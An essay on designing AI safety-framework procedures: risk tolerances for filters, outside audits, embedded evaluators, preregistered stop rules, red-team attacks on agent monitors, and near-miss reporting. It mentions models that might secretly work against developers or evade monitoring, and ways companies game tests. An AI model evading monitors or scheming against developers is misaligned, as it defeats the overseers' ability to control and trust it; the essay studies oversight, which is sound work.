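After a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the main American chemical trade association tried to repair the industry's reputation with Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety codes that its members had to adopt. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that more than 3,000 facilities reported to the government, weighted by each chemical's toxicity. Members improved more slowly than non-members, and King and Lenox found no sign that the programme had sped up members' improvement. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties.

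Later research on Responsible Care is more mixed. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) compared members' plants with similar non-member plants and found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent. In a companion study, however, they estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of roughly two-thirds. This may be because explosions attract news coverage that a slight rise in pollution does not.

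Responsible Care resembles the voluntary safety frameworks fairly closely, since worried companies wrote the rules and nobody outside enforced them. Its pollution results are a reason to doubt that such frameworks reduce dangers the public can't see. Its accident results are more encouraging, but AI catastrophes, unlike chemical plant accidents, don't happen often enough for companies to learn from them or be blamed for them.

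Compulsory planning has a better record. Fourteen American states required factories to examine how they used toxic chemicals and plan ways to reduce them, usually without setting a limit on pollution. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), Lori Bennear compared about 31,000 plants in states with and without such laws. The laws reduced toxic releases by around 30 percent, though the effect seems to have disappeared after about six years.

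California's SB 53 likewise lets a company decide most of what goes in its plan. Bennear's result suggests that forcing a company to look for problems can lead it to fix some, even when the law doesn't specify which ones. The effect probably won't be the same size for AI developers. A factory can weigh its toxic waste each year and often saves money by wasting less, whereas a developer can't measure the catastrophes it avoids, and most safeguards cost it money.

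In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel examined when companies follow through on promises to police themselves. They studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, some of which had promised to look for their own violations and report them to the government. Facilities were more likely to keep this promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when the facilities had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with a poor compliance record were less likely to keep it.

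These findings concern compliance with known rules that an inspector can check, so they apply better to a promise to isolate test environments than to a claim that a model has no hidden aims. Judged by these findings, the promises OpenAI made in the summer of 2026 had mixed prospects. Outsiders were watching the company closely, which should help, but OpenAI made some of those promises under threat. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general had sent the company a subpoena by late August, and that other states had told it to preserve its documents.

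## Design choices that tie procedures to catastrophic risk

A developer stands to lose far less from a catastrophe than the public does, so fear for its reputation won't make it careful enough about the worst outcomes. Procedures can partly correct this if they force the developer to act when the danger rises. AI developers haven't used such procedures for long enough to show that they prevent catastrophes, so most of the evidence comes from factories, medicine and aviation.

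### From a tolerated risk to a required safeguard

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) proposes that a developer first set the level of risk it will tolerate, preferably as the probability of a given amount of harm per year. The developer then uses that level to derive a threshold for a key risk indicator, which measures a sign of danger, and a matching threshold for a key control indicator, which measures its safeguards.

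Larkfield can build such a rule from figures it already has. It accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a deadly attack using Heron, and expects 20 people a year to attempt one. Suppose its biologists estimate that a model scoring above 60 percent on the laboratory questions would, without filters, give each attacker a 1 in 200 chance of success. If *f* is the share of attackers who get past the filters, then

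yearly risk ≈ 20 × *f* × 1/200 = *f*/10.

To keep *f*/10 below 1/1,000, no more than 1 attacker in 100 may get past the filters.

| Part of the rule | Larkfield's version |
|---|---|
| Tolerance | A 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a deadly attack |
| Risk indicator | Heron answers more than 60 percent of the questions |
| Required control | The filters stop at least 99 attackers in 100 |
| Action | The safety officer blocks the release, or takes Heron offline within 24 hours if it is already on sale |

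Heron scored 71 percent, so the filters have to meet the standard. The standard counts attackers rather than attempts, which matters because a filter that stops 99 percent of attempts could still let most persistent attackers through. Someone who tries 100 different tricks, each with an independent 1 percent chance of working, gets through about 63 percent of the time.

The probabilities are extremely uncertain. There might be 5 attackers a year or 100, and an unfiltered Heron might give each of them a chance of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20. With filters that stop 99 percent of attackers, the yearly risk would be between 1 in 20,000 and about 1 in 20. To stay within its tolerance under the worst of these assumptions, Larkfield could let through only 1 attacker in 5,000. It couldn't confirm that by testing, because to be 95 percent confident it would need about 15,000 skilled testers to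 try and all of them to fail. Even confirming the original standard of 1 in 100 would take about 300 testers.

Campos and colleagues give a fictional example in which a model that reaches 60 percent on the hacking benchmark Cybench needs a certain level of security to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1 percent a year. They acknowledge in a footnote that such links are still difficult to establish. They suggest structured surveys of experts, for instance asking experts which hacking tasks a model would have to master to raise a criminal group's chance of planting malware in a large company by 10 percentage points.

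A critic who expects 100 attackers can redo the calculation even with rough figures, but the calculation also makes the rule easy to game. Campos and colleagues point out that the tolerance, the alarm level and the required control depend on each other, so fixing any two determines the third. If Larkfield has already built Heron and its filters stop only 95 percent of attackers, the formula gives a yearly risk of 1 in 200. Larkfield can improve the filters or announce that it tolerates that risk. It could also apply a tolerance of 1 in 1,000 separately to ten kinds of attack, and so accept a total risk of nearly 1 in 100.

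Campos and colleagues want regulators to set the risk tolerance, as they do in aviation. The US aviation regulator requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Until AI has such a regulator, Campos and colleagues want developers to set the figures before the final training run, when there is less commercial pressure. A developer can avoid committing to a limit by naming tests without saying what results would matter. Stelling and colleagues found this in one framework, whose benchmarks could have served as risk indicators if the company had set thresholds for them.

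### What a reviewer checks

An outside firm doing a compliance review of Larkfield's rule would check that staff asked the 200 questions and that the officer blocked the release when the filters fell short. In an adequacy review, the firm would ask whether 20 attackers a year is a sensible guess. Larkfield could pass the compliance review every year even if the true number was 100.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) describes several ways to run a compliance review. In the least thorough, the company hires a big accounting firm whenever it chooses, and the firm reads documents such as organisation charts. The company announces that the review took place but does not delay any work, whatever the reviewers found. In the most thorough, accountants and technical experts return every 12 months, interview staff, and examine code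 and monitoring systems. The company publishes a summary and holds back certain work until it complies in the most important areas.

The light version is almost entirely secondary risk management, because none of its findings would change a decision. It would also miss the kind of fault that left Anthropic's contractor platforms without biological filters for eleven months. Nobody could have found the faulty setting by looking at an organisation chart, but a technical expert might have asked why platforms with 50,000 users never produced an alert.

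Homewood and colleagues cite research from other fields suggesting that employees work more carefully when they expect an audit, and that they sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from their managers. They also warn that staff may censor themselves, that a mistaken review can create false confidence, and that reviewers can leak secrets. Security is a concern even with a reputable reviewer. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

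### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence on outside review comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit. The regulator recertified each audit team every two years, limited it to 15 factories a year, and could disqualify an auditor who filed inaccurate reports. No audit firm could work for the same factory more than three years in a row. But the factories chose and paid their own auditors, and often paid less than it would have cost to take the measurements.

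Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state regulator for two years. Half of the 473 factories in the study, chosen at random, had to use a randomly assigned auditor. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover honest work and leave a modest profit. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

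Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported in 29 percent of audits that a factory was within the legal limit, and a suspicious number of readings fell just below it. Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to file such a false report. Auditors who worked for factories in both groups reported more truthfully on those under the new rules, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from hiring more honest people.

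Factories under the new rules also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. This is unusually good evidence that changing an auditing procedure can reduce the primary risk as well as improve the paperwork.

Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed, though they have some non-experimental evidence that the pay for accuracy helped. They also caution that the results may not apply elsewhere. Nobody can measure a model's chance of causing a catastrophe the way an engineer can measure a chimney's smoke a second time to check the first reading, but a second team could repeat a random fifth of the tests on Heron's filters without telling the first team in advance which ones. The regulator in Gujarat could close a factory, a power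 that no reviewer has over an AI developer.

### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies have since started doing so, on different terms.

| | Anthropic's written policy | Anthropic's embedded evaluators | OpenAI's embedded assessors |
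|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects them | Anthropic, with the Trust's approval | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What triggers a review | A request from the Trust, or major redactions in a report on a model past the automated-research threshold | An agreement with each evaluator | An agreement with each assessor |
| What they can see | The Risk Report, almost unredacted | For METR, roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff can see | Models, code, data and staff, depending on the task |
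| What they can publish | Anything that isn't confidential | Depends on the tier; METR doesn't need approval | Depends on the agreement; OpenAI can ask Apollo for redactions |

The automatic trigger in Anthropic's policy is weak because it applies only once Anthropic itself concludes that a model has passed the threshold for automated research. A company that is reluctant to declare a crossing therefore also avoids the review. The condition about redactions is better designed, because the officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust can each decide alone that a report meets it. An evaluator who already works on site doesn't have to wait for either condition.

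NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story from October, describes the closest match to the original pledge. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems, though not to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on biological and chemical weapons in the August Risk Report, has less freedom and needs approval to publish.

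Anthropic's first named evaluator, Accenture, was a more awkward choice. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't do other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may do excellent work, but displeasing Anthropic could put their joint business at risk, as well as the fee for the review.

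OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

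thezvi praises the choice of assessors but thinks the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes others who agree. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with any employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

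Neither company has adopted most of the Gujarat reforms. Both choose their own reviewers, and neither has announced a central fund, random repeat checks by a second team, or pay that depends on accuracy. Some nonprofit evaluators do have their own funding, and METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Independent funding removes the temptation to please a client for a fee, but an evaluator that publishes something damaging could still lose its access when the agreement ends.

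*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This is sensible for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but without a deadline, a company could keep a serious finding unpublished by never finishing the repair. Software researchers often deal with this by giving a company 90 days and then publishing even if the flaw isn't fixed.

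### Deciding before the results arrive

Reviewers can find a danger without anyone being obliged to act on it. Before testing begins, Larkfield could state in writing that it will stop the launch if outside testers get Heron to give complete instructions for making a known pathogen despite its filters. The safety officer would then have until noon the next day to withdraw Heron from customer trials. Only the board could overrule him, and it would have to publish its reasons within 30 days. Larkfield also would not launch if the testers hadn't finished by the launch date.

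Without that last rule, Larkfield could avoid a bad result by starting the tests late. Larkfield also has to say who acts. Campos and colleagues propose separating the managers who make risky decisions from a chief risk officer who challenges them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer does some of both, overseeing the policy and approving releases.

Medical research offers some evidence that committing in advance helps. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin's *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015) examined 55 large American trials aimed at preventing or treating heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later, after researchers had begun to register their main outcome before collecting data. Other things changed over the same period, so registration may not explain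 the whole drop. But it stopped researchers from measuring many outcomes and presenting the most flattering one as the goal, and a developer with dozens of safety tests faces a similar temptation.

A rule fixed in advance can miss a danger nobody expected, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for moving away from fixed tests. Larkfield can allow for this by letting staff add reasons to stop after seeing the results, but not remove any.

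The rule must also fix how many times staff run a test. Suppose a dangerous model's answers vary, so it fails a test only 80 percent of the time. If Larkfield runs the test five times and reports only the best result, the model has about a 67 percent chance of passing (1 − 0.8⁵). A company could also set a condition that no plausible result would meet, then truthfully report that it has never broken its own rule.

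### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI's September proposal would require safety documentation before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues, which would move the decision to an earlier stage. The run would stop unless someone made a good argument for continuing it.

Such documentation might contain claims like the four that Apollo has agreed to assess at OpenAI: that training didn't encourage models to work secretly against their developers, that demanding tests don't bring out this behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. If the last claim proved false, engineers might have to repair the monitoring before training continued. ITPro reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, so outsiders may be able to check part of the argument.

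There is no direct evidence yet that safety cases make training safer. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes them as arguments about deploying a system. But a model in training changes every day, so an argument that was sound in the first week may be out of date by the fourth. The developer would have to renew it at set points, or whenever the model's abilities jumped.

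Frequent renewals would make it tempting to reuse old text. If a pause costs Larkfield $3 million a day, a reviewer who wants another week has to justify $21 million, while accepting last month's argument with a new date costs the company nothing. The Nimrod safety case was largely a form-filling exercise, even though its writers had years to complete it. To guard against this, the reviewer could state before each renewal what evidence would make them refuse.

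### Attacking the safeguards

Developers can learn more about a safeguard by trying to defeat it than by reading its description. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, it reported on a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, where one METR employee and one from Redwood Research also found new vulnerabilities. Such exercises cost little compared with training a frontier model, and their success at both companies suggests that written assurances about monitoring deserve little trust until someone has tested them.

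A company can do simpler tests every day. Larkfield could test each route by which people reach Heron, including the platforms its contractors use, by sending a question that the filters ought to block. If it has 100 routes and checks 5 at random each day, it will discover a switched-off filter after 20 days on average, whereas Anthropic's gap lasted eleven months. The list of routes should come from records of actual traffic, because a list based on the policy would omit any route that the policy's writers forgot.

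A developer can still make an attack exercise look reassuring by choosing a narrow target, hiring weak attackers, and announcing that it has fixed every flaw they found. The announcement gives little information about the flaws they missed. Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake from the overlap between two samples, and Larkfield can estimate its total number of flaws the same way. Suppose two teams work independently, one finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and 3 flaws are on both lists. The estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 3 = 40. The teams have found 19 different flaws, which leaves about 21. The true number is probably higher, since both teams tend to find the easy ones, but even this rough estimate is more informative than a claim to have fixed every known flaw.

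### Reporting near misses

Some dangers first appear as near misses. In December 1974 a TWA crew approaching an airport near Washington misunderstood an instruction, and their airliner hit a hill, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same hill. They told United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

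The American aviation regulator responded by setting up a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. NASA has no power to punish pilots, and it removes their names before sharing the lessons with the whole industry.

A low number of safety reports can mean that people are afraid to report problems, rather than that operations are safe. Danish air traffic controllers filed about 15 reports a year until 2001, when Denmark changed its law to keep reports confidential and protect the people who made them. They filed more than 900 in the first year after the change, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by aviation safety specialists. The law also made reporting compulsory, so protection may not explain the whole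 increase, and the figures don't show how many accidents the reports prevented.

Campos and colleagues recommend that AI developers adopt the same principle, which aviation calls a "just culture". A system like NASA's could have helped AI companies in 2026. If OpenAI had shared the warning signs its staff saw in May, Anthropic might have searched its own records for break-ins two months earlier than it did.

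Anthropic has a good internal system for reporting breaches of its policy, and since February 2026 staff have also been able to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The board gets an update every quarter. But many near misses don't break any rule. If an engineer at Larkfield noticed that a model had almost escaped from a test environment that met every requirement, she would have no breach to report. To catch near misses, a reporting system has to invite reports of them as well as of misconduct.

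Staff also need to believe that they can safely talk to outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees shortly before it announced its outside assessors. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with third-party evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the employees broke its rules on sensitive information. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Either way, Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and an evaluator who depends on conversations with them may learn less.

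A company could also encourage staff to submit hundreds of trivial reports and then publish the total as proof of its openness. A better measure would be how many reports led engineers to change something, and how long those changes took.

### Power's remedies and binding consequences

Besides protecting honest judgements that turn out to be wrong, Power wants organisations to let people challenge the control system itself.

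Larkfield's biologist may think that the 200 questions test textbook knowledge and miss the practical advice a novice would need. Nobody has broken a rule, so she needs a way to object to the rule itself. Anthropic invites internal criticism of each Risk Report, and outside reviewers also recommend ways to reduce risk. But to change the policy, a critic has to persuade the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who propose all changes to the board. Larkfield could go further by letting any employee submit an objection to the board and requiring a written answer within 30 days. This process can become a ritual too. If staff raise 50 objections in three years and the company changes nothing, it is probably collecting criticism mainly to appear to listen.

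The Danish figures give some support to Power's case for protecting honest judgement, since people shared far more once the law protected them. But many critics of safety frameworks want harsher consequences, with some reason, because if no one is penalised when a promise isn't kept, a company can make promises just for publicity.

The two demands conflict less if the consequences attach to actions rather than estimates. Suppose Larkfield's officer estimates that 1 attacker in 150 can beat the filters, records his reasons, and later learns that the true figure is 1 in 40. He shouldn't lose his job for an honest mistake, or the next officer will write that the figure "cannot be determined". If the tests show 1 in 40 and he releases Heron anyway, he has broken the rule and should face the penalty. Aviation makes a similar distinction between honest errors and deliberate violations. Someone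 other than the officer's boss should decide which kind a case is, because the boss may want to hide a mistake or find a scapegoat.

### Goals and hard commitments

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a much softer commitment than the company's old promise to pause. Anthropic openly grades its own progress towards public goals, shares the Roadmap with all full-time employees, and promises to report missed goals in its Risk Reports. It also says it will "strive to avoid" making a goal easier simply because the company couldn't reach it.

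| | Roadmap goal | Hard commitment |
|---|---|---|
| If the company misses it | It reports the miss and may set a new goal | It has to stop or delay the work |
| Who judges | The company | Ideally an outsider |
| Works best when | Nobody yet knows how to do it | The company can do it but would rather not pay |
| Likely abuse | Easy goals and generous grades | Vague wording, or a refusal to declare a threshold crossed |

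The record so far is short. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had met two goals by launching its "moonshot" research projects on security and completing an internal report on how different rules for storing data could improve its safeguards. Both may well be useful, but a company can launch a project or finish a report without making anything safer. The goal of finding jailbreaks better than the bounty hunters do, which Anthropic reported completing in October, is more informative because it measures a result.

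Goals make sense for the moonshot projects, since nobody can promise a discovery by a certain date, but they make less sense for known precautions. Larkfield already knows how to check that its filters run on every route to Heron. It could therefore promise to close within 24 hours any route where they don't, and accept an outside check and a penalty if it breaks the promise. A company could keep such a promise at modest cost, and doing so would have directly addressed a failure like the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

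A scorecard can also hide the most important failures. If Larkfield meets eight of its ten goals, it can report an 80 percent success rate, even if the two it missed were the only ones that would have made a catastrophe less likely.

| Design | Primary risk addressed | Evidence | Likely way of being gamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance with paired indicators | Release of a model whose safeguards are too weak for its abilities | Use in aviation; for AI, Campos and colleagues offer only a fictional example | Choosing a tolerance that fits the existing safeguards |
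| Compliance review | Safeguards that exist only on paper | Research from other fields, cited by Homewood and colleagues | Reviewing documents and delaying nothing |
| Adequacy review by embedded evaluators | Wrong assumptions and dangers the company has missed | Early outside reviews; no measured effect on risk | Choosing friendly reviewers and limiting their access |
| Random assignment, central pay and repeat checks | Hidden dangers behind false reports | The experiment by Duflo and colleagues, which found less pollution | Steering repeat checks towards easy claims |
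| Decisions fixed in advance | Release despite a bad result | Fewer positive results in registered medical trials | Conditions that no result would meet, or repeated tests |
| Safety cases before training continues | Harm during training | None yet for AI; mixed experience elsewhere | Reusing old arguments |
| Attacks on safeguards | Filters and monitors that don't work | New flaws that METR helped find at two companies | Narrow targets and weak attackers |
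| Protected near-miss reporting | Faults that could cause a later catastrophe | A large rise in reports in Denmark; effect on accidents unknown | Counting trivial reports |
| Challenge and protection for honest judgement | Bad rules and concealed doubts | Indirect support from aviation | Collecting objections and ignoring them |
| Graded public goals | Slow progress on difficult safeguards | A few goals that Anthropic reports achieving | Easy goals and generous self-grading |
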